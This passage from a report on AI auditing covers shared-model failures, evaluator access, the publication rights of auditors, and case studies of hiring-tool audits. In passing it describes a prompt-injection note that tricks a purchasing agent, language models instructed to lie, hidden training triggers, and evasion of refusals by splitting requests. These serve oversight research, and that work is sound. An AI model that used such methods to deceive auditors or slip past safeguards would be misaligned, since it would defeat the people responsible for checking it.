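Auditors have started to use AI agents to test controls and search records. An auditor with no financial ties to a developer could therefore still depend on the developer's model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses "substrate" for the parts an AI system relies on, such as its underlying model, tools, safety filters and hosting. Systems that share these parts tend to fail in the same cases. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a note that tricks a company's AI purchasing agent into ignoring a suspicious invoice. If the auditor's agent runs on the same model, the note may well trick it too.

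Suppose that the company's agent and the auditor's agent each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). If the misses have a correlation of *ρ* and each agent misses a share *p* of faults, the chance that both miss a fault is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The auditor would then miss 55% of the faults that had already escaped the company's agent, instead of the 10% it would miss with no correlation. With a correlation of 1, the auditor would catch none of them.

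Adding agents of the same kind helps little. If every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* agents are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand agents are equivalent to slightly fewer than two. Switching to another company's model helps, but perhaps not enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. Those judges were rating text, so AI auditors might do better or worse.

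Their protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how separate the auditor's AI tools are from the auditee's, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit would therefore get 0 if the auditor's AI tools shared the auditee's model, filters, tools and hosting, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor. If either side refuses to disclose what its AI systems run on, the grade for separate tools cannot exceed 1. The protocol also requires that a named person sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

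Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit team using an agent from the same model family would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure comes from values they assumed, not measured, including a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds. Using the lowest grade also assumes that a 1 for control is as bad as a 1 for AI tools, which nobody has shown.

Many of the best AI tools an auditor could use come from the frontier AI companies under audit. An auditor of OpenAI could use Anthropic's models instead of OpenAI's, but would then rely on a competitor of OpenAI, which might also be the auditor's next client. Ordinary software and human checks avoid this problem where they are adequate.

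### Working inside the company or outside it

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Embedded evaluators can question engineers, follow decisions as staff make them and learn which records to ask for, but they also risk the cultural capture that Lilian Edwards warned about. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. An outsider who tests only the public product is much less dependent on the developer but can't see nearly as much.

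DeAngelo's distinction between finding a problem and reporting it helps compare embedded and distant audit teams. Suppose an embedded team finds 70% of serious faults and reports 80% of those, while a distant team finds 30% and reports 95% of those. The embedded team then reports 56% of all serious faults, and the distant team reports 28.5%. The embedded team would have to withhold nearly six in ten of its findings before the distant team reported more faults.

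These invented numbers favour embedding, but they give every fault equal weight. A friendly evaluator may be most tempted to leave out the findings that would hurt the company most, which could include the most dangerous faults. Readers may also trust an embedded team more because it had good access, and so be more misled by what it leaves out.

*Key Institutional Considerations* raises a different objection, that embedding lets developers influence which questions evaluators ask as well as the answers they reach. Evaluators inside a developer tend to study its models and safeguards before release. A hospital also needs to know how a system affects its own staff and patients, and evaluators can't learn that at the developer's offices.

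Dividing the work could provide some of the benefits of both. An embedded team could collect the evidence, while a second team, with no ties to the developer's staff and a different source of funding, drew the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for their higher assurance levels, where an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. The second team would still depend on what the first had chosen to collect, so it would need the right to request more evidence and repeat some tests. The developer would also have to give up the power to remove the embedded team at will, because otherwise it could still dismiss an auditor that someone else had chosen and paid for.

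## Access: what the auditor may see, test and ask

An independent auditor, one the developer can't choose, pay or dismiss, is willing to report faults but needs access to find them. If it can't see what is wrong, it will pass a bad developer.

### Kinds of access

The invented developer promised to hold back any model too good at cyberattacks. An auditor who can only use the model could ask it for help with an attack and see what it answers. The auditor would need the test logs to learn whether the developer ran its own tests before release. If the logs showed that the model was released despite exceeding the threshold, the auditor would want the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and would probably want to talk to someone who attended.

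| Kind of access | Question it helps to answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | How does the model respond to these prompts? | Responses to prompts nobody tried |
| Model internals | Does the model have abilities or triggers that it doesn't show in ordinary tests? | Whether staff follow the safety rules |
| Training data | Could the model have learned dangerous material, or seen the test questions? | What it actually learned |
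| Logs | Which tests ran, when, and on which version? | Anything nobody recorded |
| Documents | What did the developer promise, know and decide? | Work that departs from the documents |
| Staff interviews | How do people make decisions in practice? | What staff hide or don't know |
| Computing power | Does the result hold over many repeats and harder attempts? | Faults the tests weren't designed to find |
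| Time | Does the model still look safe after auditors have built tests for it? | Later changes to the model |
| Freedom to change the scope | Does a fault in one place also exist elsewhere? | Places the auditor never thinks to look |

Computing power, time and freedom to change the scope mainly affect how much an auditor can get out of the other kinds of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that extra documents are little use to evaluators who have no time to read them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks often find only obvious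 weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

### The case against black-box audits

Most of the debate has been about access to the model itself. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. It also lets the auditor train the model further. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability a language model gives to each possible next word.

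*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate. Until then, every publicly known outside audit of the leading models had been black-box, and some developers wanted to keep it that way. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

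They object first that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million because somebody planted a secret trigger in its training data. An auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards misbehaving, and search in that direction. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on closed models by using this method on an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed one.

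Black-box tests also make it hard to tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Only a lack of knowledge would still protect the public if a user got round the safeguards. An auditor who can retrain the model can test whether it has the knowledge, because retraining on a small number of harmful examples has almost entirely undone the safety training of some models.

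Showing that a fault is absent is especially hard from outputs alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't, as evidence that it doesn't. Showing that the model's internals don't represent whether a user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence, although methods for reading internals are still imperfect.

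They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documents, training data and the results of internal tests. For example, an auditor who knew that a developer had trained a model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people could look for the biases that such a group would pass on.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a more favourable view of black-box access. They consider it the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. It also works on any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognise a test or a developer gives auditors a different version from the one its customers use. They don't claim that black-box access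 is always enough, and they leave open when an auditor needs more.

### An experiment on what access buys

Cen returned to that question two years later with two colleagues in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They simulated thousands of audits and varied what the auditor had to work with. The simulated auditor was a small neural network, which they call a probe, that received information from a target model and had to answer an audit question about that model.

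They varied three resources. For access, the probe at first saw only the target's output, then also a raw score or word probabilities, and then the activations of the target's hidden layers (the layers between a neural network's input and output), one after another. For data, they varied the number of queries, and for computing power, the size of the probe.

They trained probes 64 times on every combination of the three resources and tested them on cases not used in training. They could then draw contour lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. Where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, adding more of that resource doesn't improve performance.

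In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers, and the probe used between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe cut the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries cut it by 4 to 10 points, as long as the probe was fairly large. Access to internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

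This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs. If an auditor simply counts selections, with half of the *n* queries from each group and selection rates near 50%, the typical error in the measured gap is about 1 ÷ √*n*, which is 0.50 with four queries, 0.10 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. A city that wanted better bias audits of hiring tools would therefore gain more from demanding additional records than from demanding the model's weights.

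The second task was to detect falsified answers. An auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction is reversed but appears just as confident. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 is perfect.

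With bare predictions, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of their size or how many queries they had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Averaged over the other resources, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. This brought the score to roughly 0.69, so even with full access the average probe made many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

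A developer willing to falsify answers might also falsify the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, because activations across many layers would have to be consistent with each other, but their simulated developer didn't attempt this.

The third task used four large language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model had judged statements true or false, with hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

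| AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing layer. Each layer beyond the first added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.91 on Google's model and 0.78 on Mistral's. Full access added 0.08 on Google's model and 0.21 on Mistral's, so a rule about access based on Google's model would be too weak for Mistral's.

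Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. In the first, the model denied knowing something when a user said they meant harm. In the second, it chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicted its earlier description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind, it fell to 0.49 for Meta's model and 0.47 for Mistral's, which is no better than guessing.

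### Is more access always better?

More access sometimes made these results worse. On the kind of lie where the probes ended up no better than chance, they did best with word probabilities and slightly worse once given access to hidden layers. For probes with that access, more transcripts also lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suspect that these probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

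Extra access could harm an audit in practice because real auditors, unlike an ideal one, may not know which information to ignore. For example, an auditor who tested a lie detector only on familiar kinds of lie would see a score of 0.99 and trust it, although it might be useless against the lies that mattered. The auditor could avoid this by first testing the detector on several unfamiliar kinds of lie, which takes data and time rather than deeper access to the model.

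The study weakens the claim that auditors always need the deepest access. Access to one layer was nearly as good as access to all of them for most of the language models, and internals hardly mattered for the fairness gap. A developer that refuses to reveal internals could sometimes offer more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues had argued that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes. Their main example was the hidden trigger, which is very hard to find from outputs even for an auditor with all the training data. Whether one kind of access can replace another seems to depend on the task. More data nearly replaced internals in detecting lies, but no number of queries replaced them in detecting falsified answers.

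None of the three tasks involved searching for a rare failure, so Casper and colleagues' strongest argument still stands. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier exercise that supports it. Three teams with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, and a fourth team, limited to the model's outputs, did not. The evidence is thin because only one team had limited access, and that team may simply have been weaker.

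The finding about computing power is also limited to the size of the probe, which had at most 200,000 parameters. An auditor of a frontier model needs computing power mostly to run the model itself, perhaps many thousands of times on long tasks, and the experiment didn't measure that. The targets in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs. The contour lines also show the best of 64 runs on the test cases, which somewhat overstates the probes' performance, since an auditor wouldn't know in advance which run would be best.

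### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it has to assume | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks, through several versions of the model, plus some internal information | The company's statements are true | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks |
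| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews over several months | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving it | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models for several years, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No large training run took place in secret |
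| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Nobody has an evasion method unknown to the designers | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the invented developer could test the model for help with cyberattacks, but would largely have to rely on the company's account of its own tests. At AAL-2, it could rerun some of those tests, read the release records and confirm that the model it examined was the one customers use. It could still miss a second, more dangerous model that the company never mentioned. At AAL-3, it would have a good chance of finding that model, because it could compare the company's computing capacity with the training runs it had declared. AAL-4 is for cases where even that record might be false. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an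 agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Both might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon, but Brundage and colleagues call those dates uncertain. One obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably track everything a company's computers do. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had also not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

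A single access level can hide an uneven audit. A team might have the model's weights but only a week to study them, or months of interviews but no access to internals. Papers also define the levels differently. Brundage and colleagues include raw output scores in the mostly black-box access of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. An audit report would be more informative if it listed what the auditor received, for how long, and what the developer refused, instead of giving only a level.

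### What developers fear, and how to protect it

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A competitor would pay a great deal to know how a leading model was trained. An outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design by analysing its word probabilities. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. Evaluators often need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Logs and training data may contain private information about users and other people, and export controls can restrict what foreign staff see.

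Access also takes up staff time and can delay a release. If evaluators have a model for 20 working days, the developer may change it so much in that time that customers get a different model from the one tested.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) described talks between evaluators and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. The developers worried that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

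Both measures would protect secrets, but each could weaken the audit. An engineer is less likely to criticise a manager in front of a minder, and a developer that watches the tests can prepare for the next ones. Brundage and colleagues want tests to run in secure environments where the auditee cannot observe or influence them. The ban on working at two developers would also leave an evaluation firm with fewer clients, and more dependent on each, if it applied to the whole firm rather than to individuals. Applying it only to the people who have seen the secrets would avoid most of that problem.

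Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors pose the greatest risk of leaks. Developers regularly hire researchers from one another, and those researchers take what they know with them. An auditor under a strict confidentiality agreement may be less of a risk than an employee who is about to leave. This argument is stronger for know-how than for weights, which a single careless auditor could expose.

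To protect secrets, auditors could work at the developer's offices, on computers that the company issues and monitors, and under agreements that make them liable for leaks. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. An audit firm could let two or three people read the most sensitive files while their colleagues saw only the conclusions. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, and sends them into nuclear facilities, where the secrets are at least as dangerous.

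Another option is to let auditors run white-box tests without handing them the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and auditors send in calculations through a restricted connection. They could first develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit them to run on the real one. The connection needs careful design, because the answers to some innocent-looking requests would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

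Secure hardware could hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that no customers use. Auditors can already work on site under a confidentiality agreement. This costs more in travel and supervision, and it exposes them to the social pressures of working among the people they are auditing.

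Some conflicts over access will remain however good the security is. According to Reuters, the information an auditor needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information the developer regards as crucial intellectual property. For instance, details of how a safety filter works would help an auditor find its weaknesses, but they would also help a rival copy it and an attacker get round it. The developer shouldn't settle such conflicts alone. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation and want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An auditor that couldn't see the filter's test results would then report that it had no basis for calling the filter effective. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would often be safest refusing access.

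### How a truthful report can mislead

Suppose the invented developer's auditors accurately report that they tested its public chatbot for three weeks and found no serious ability to help with cyberattacks. But they never saw the version of the same model that the company's engineers use, which can run programs and has no filter. A hospital that reads "independent audit finds no serious problem" will probably assume that the auditors looked at the company's riskiest system.

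Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as if it applied to the whole. This can happen when auditors see only the best-behaved of a developer's many systems, or when the developer later connects the audited model to new tools or relaxes a filter. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. A model might refuse to plan an attack but help with each step when a program splits the plan into harmless-looking requests. A company may also put strong safeguards on its public product but protect the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could take the model and run it without those safeguards.

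The effect on a reader can be large. The strong audit described at the start of this report caught 80% of developers with bad practice, and a clean opinion from it left an 8% chance that a developer was bad. Suppose that bad practice is equally likely to be in any one of five parts of a company, and that the auditors may examine only one. They would then catch 16% of bad developers (0.80 × 0.20), and the chance of bad practice after a clean opinion would be

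(0.30 × 0.84) ÷ (0.30 × 0.84 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.252 ÷ 0.917, or about 27%.

The auditors would be as skilled and honest as before, but their clean opinion would be worth little more than the weak audit's, which left a 29% chance. If the developer chose which part they examined, it could steer them away from the bad part every time.

Disputes about scope have already begun. METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident in August 2026 covered only seven questions agreed in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the assessments OpenAI arranged in November gave evaluators less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that one of the evaluators, Apollo Research, has since complained that OpenAI limited it to "one part of one model's training",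 and that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

A narrow audit can still be useful to a reader with a narrow question. A bank that plans to use one chatbot for one purpose may want exactly that system tested, in the form it will use. An auditor with unlimited scope could also burden a company with endless requests. A workable compromise is to agree the starting scope in advance but let the auditor extend it when the evidence points beyond it. If the chatbot's auditors found a log entry from the unfiltered version, they could ask to test that version. If the company refused, they could say so beside their conclusion, provided the company could not remove the statement.

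## Publication rights: who decides what is reported, and when

An auditor can write in its report that the company refused it access, but an outsider such as a hospital will learn this only if the statement is published, which usually depends on the auditor's contract. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), nondisclosure agreements almost always covered algorithm auditors' reports. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found that frontier AI developers typically gave outsiders non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. The developers could also substantially influence whether and when the results appeared.

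### Six separate rights

A contract can grant or withhold several publication rights separately. The most basic is the right to publish at all. Another is the right to publish unfavorable findings, because a company may allow publication only when it likes the result.

Suppose that 1,000 developers hire the strong auditors described at the start of this report, and another 1,000, no better or worse, hire nobody. On the earlier figures, 275 of the audited developers fail, 240 of them with bad practice. If companies don't publish those failures, a clean opinion is as reliable as before, but a hospital can't tell the 275 from the 1,000 that were never audited. For any developer without a published report, the hospital faces a 42% chance of bad practice (540 ÷ 1,275). If the failures were published, it would know that the chance was 87% for a developer that had failed.

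Clean opinions are more reliable when the auditor has the right to publish without the auditee's edits. If companies could have half of the 275 bad reports reworded into clean ones, the chance that a company with a clean opinion has bad practices would rise from 8% to 21%. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. But a company that sees a draft can catch factual errors and leaked secrets. A contract can let the company comment on the draft and leave every decision about the text to the auditor.

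Auditors also need the right to disclose the terms of the engagement, including who paid, who set the scope and what the company could veto. Otherwise readers can't tell which of the other rights the auditor had.

The right to correct the auditee's public account matters because many people read only the press release. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed that, by a method of the American Civil Liberties Union, it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups". As Raji and colleagues point out, that claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its face photos. An auditor who has agreed not to comment publicly cannot add such a qualification.

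Finally, an auditor may need the right to report its findings to a regulator in confidence. American financial auditors have a similar duty. If a company's board fails to address a serious illegal act that the auditor has reported to it, the board or, failing that, the auditor must tell the securities regulator within days. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over its report to the regulator.

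### Two audits of hiring tools

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it paid O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, for an audit. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client and groups representing job seekers. It did not examine the training data or the code, although HireVue told The Markup that it had not limited ORCAA's access.

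ORCAA found that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also warned that this was not a comprehensive audit, that it had not covered the assessments HireVue builds for particular clients, and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable sentence as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", which made it sound like a verdict on all the company's assessments. HireVue did mention that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case", which is nearly the opposite of what the report said.

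Readers could not easily check what the audit report said. On the day of the announcement, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), on ORCAA's website, directed visitors to HireVue for the report. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* found that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

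Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. HireVue's chief executive disputed this criticism, and its chief data scientist said the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but O'Neil, who was best placed to settle the matter, could not speak about it.

The audit was probably somewhat useful inside the company. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for people to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the gap to very short answers, began scoring those automatically, and reported that the gap had closed. ORCAA included this in its report but took HireVue's word that it had made the promised changes.

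The second company, pymetrics, uses online games to screen applicants. In 2020 it paid Northeastern University $104,465 for an audit by a team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings, so that pymetrics could not make payment depend on a good result.

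Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* publishes the contract and the budget. The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to review anything the team planned to publish. The company could ask for the removal of proprietary information and could delay publication for up to another 30 days to file a patent. It could not otherwise edit the text or limit its circulation. If the findings were bad, pymetrics could start repairs during the 30-day review and have the report describe them alongside the faults.

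| Right | HireVue audit | Pymetrics audit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at all | HireVue distributed the report | Yes |
| Publish bad findings | Report doesn't say | Yes, after 30 days |
| Publish without the company's edits | Report doesn't say | Yes, apart from proprietary information |
| Disclose the terms | Report doesn't describe them | Contract and budget are online |
| Correct the company's account | O'Neil said she could not comment | Yes |
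| Tell a regulator in confidence | Report doesn't say | Only if the law or an agency required it, and after telling pymetrics |

The last row shows a gap in even a good contract. Wilson's team could have published a bad finding but could not have volunteered confidential evidence to a regulator without the company's knowledge.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reported that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. The team confirmed that the company's code tested each model for bias before release, and they tried to get a biased model past the test and failed. One section of the public version is blank, with a note that pymetrics asked for the redaction and a reference to a later version without the secrets. That later version is an academic paper with four pymetrics employees among its authors. It states that the employees did not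 alter the audit's methods or results, but sharing authorship with the auditee weakens the appearance of independence.

Critics mostly objected to the audit's scope. The team had agreed in advance not to question the company's measure of fairness (the usual 0.80 threshold for the impact ratio) or test combinations of race and sex. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) cited the audit as an example of work limited to a narrow range of concerns that the developer sets beforehand. Brookings considered the audit much more thorough and open than HireVue's, but noted that it published no bias figures for finished models. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity certifies auditors, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that neither company's report was really an audit, because the field had no standards.

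The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, described the audit more broadly than the auditors had. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, she said pymetrics had hired the Northeastern team to make sure its tests had no disparate impact by race or gender. The team had checked models only before release, using data from past players of the games. It had not examined the company's yearly checks on how those models treated real applicants.

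That omission later proved important. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the vendor was pymetrics. For 10.62% of the 1,746 positions, the algorithms recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Pymetrics's own analysis had pooled applicants across employers and positions and found no disparity large enough to attract legal scrutiny.

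This does not prove the 2020 audit wrong. A model can pass a test on past players and still treat the people who apply for a particular job unequally, and pymetrics may have changed its methods since. Publication rights did not widen the audit's scope, but they let anyone who read the report in 2021 see that nobody outside the company had checked the results for real applicants.

### What happened when researchers named companies

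Researchers who test a public product without a contract don't need the company's permission to publish. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and named three suppliers: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which makes Face++. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group for which all five products did worst.

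| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. These results fit the idea that publicly naming companies makes them more likely to act on a finding, but they don't fully establish it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't know whether they had improved as well. The researchers did not choose the named companies at random, and five companies are too few to average out other differences. The named companies may already have been working on better versions.

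The companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, so part of the improvement could be proxy compliance. A company could tune its software to those 1,270 politicians' faces without improving it as much for everyone else. A stronger study would test many companies, publicly name a random half, and then retest them all on new photographs.

Even if naming did cause the improvement, it may work less well for other faults. Raji told The Markup that people can grasp the problem from photographs and error rates, but that bias in something like an interest-rate algorithm is harder to relate to. A weakness in how a developer decides to release its models would be harder still to explain, and outsiders could not find it without the company's help.

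### The case for confidentiality

Publishing a way round a model's safety filter would help attackers until the developer fixed it. Security researchers handle this by telling the company first and publishing after a set period. Wilson's team modelled its 30-day period on this practice. A set period protects the public only if the company can fix the fault in time. Some weaknesses in AI models have no quick fix, so an auditor might have to report that a fault exists and how serious it is without publishing how to exploit it.

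Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which an auditor can usually do by leaving out technical details, as the redacted pymetrics report did.

Candour is harder to protect, because fewer companies might volunteer for audits if publication were guaranteed. Companies' lawyers have told O'Neil that if her firm found a problem they could not fix, they would lose "plausible deniability". She told The Markup that this was the most common reason she didn't get a job. The study by Bommasani and colleagues depended on pymetrics voluntarily sharing its data under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence. Lichtenberg reports that they feared their findings might discourage other vendors from doing the same.

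The best-known argument for confidentiality comes from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run a system for American pilots, controllers and mechanics to report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish anyone. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Few pilots would describe their errors so freely if the reports went straight to the regulator, which can suspend their licences.

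The comparison with AI audits is imperfect. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but readers could easily guess which of six frontier AI developers an anonymous report described. Airlines also do not advertise their pilots' reports as proof of safety. A developer that uses an audit to win customers has a weaker claim to withhold the result from them.

The usual reply is that the auditor should give the full report to a regulator and publish a summary in a standard form. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the unredacted report to company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to outsiders. The EU's Digital Services Act already splits platforms' audit reports this way, and METR's published reviews of frontier developers also leave out confidential material.

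This arrangement protects security and trade secrets well, provided the regulator can keep the information confidential. It protects candour less well, because the regulator, unlike NASA, may be able to punish the company. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by promising lighter penalties for faults a company reveals and promptly repairs. The auditor should also write the public summary and decide on the redactions, after hearing the company's objections. If a redaction would change a reader's view of the conclusion, the auditor needs to disclose that in the summary.

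### Standard reports and audit cards

A company finds it harder to leave out an awkward fact if every report has a place for it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard record to accompany each AI evaluation. It covers who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model.

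A card for the HireVue audit would have listed the one product ORCAA examined, the absence of tests on code or data, and the repairs ORCAA had not verified. HireVue could still have written a misleading press release, but journalists and customers could have checked it against a single public page. A card can also become a ritual if auditors fill it with phrases such as "appropriate access" instead of specific entries.

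In January 2026, audit cards were still a proposal rather than a common requirement, and Brundage and colleagues described standards for outside assessments as "nascent". They want every report to follow a standard structure covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

### Protection for researchers without a contract

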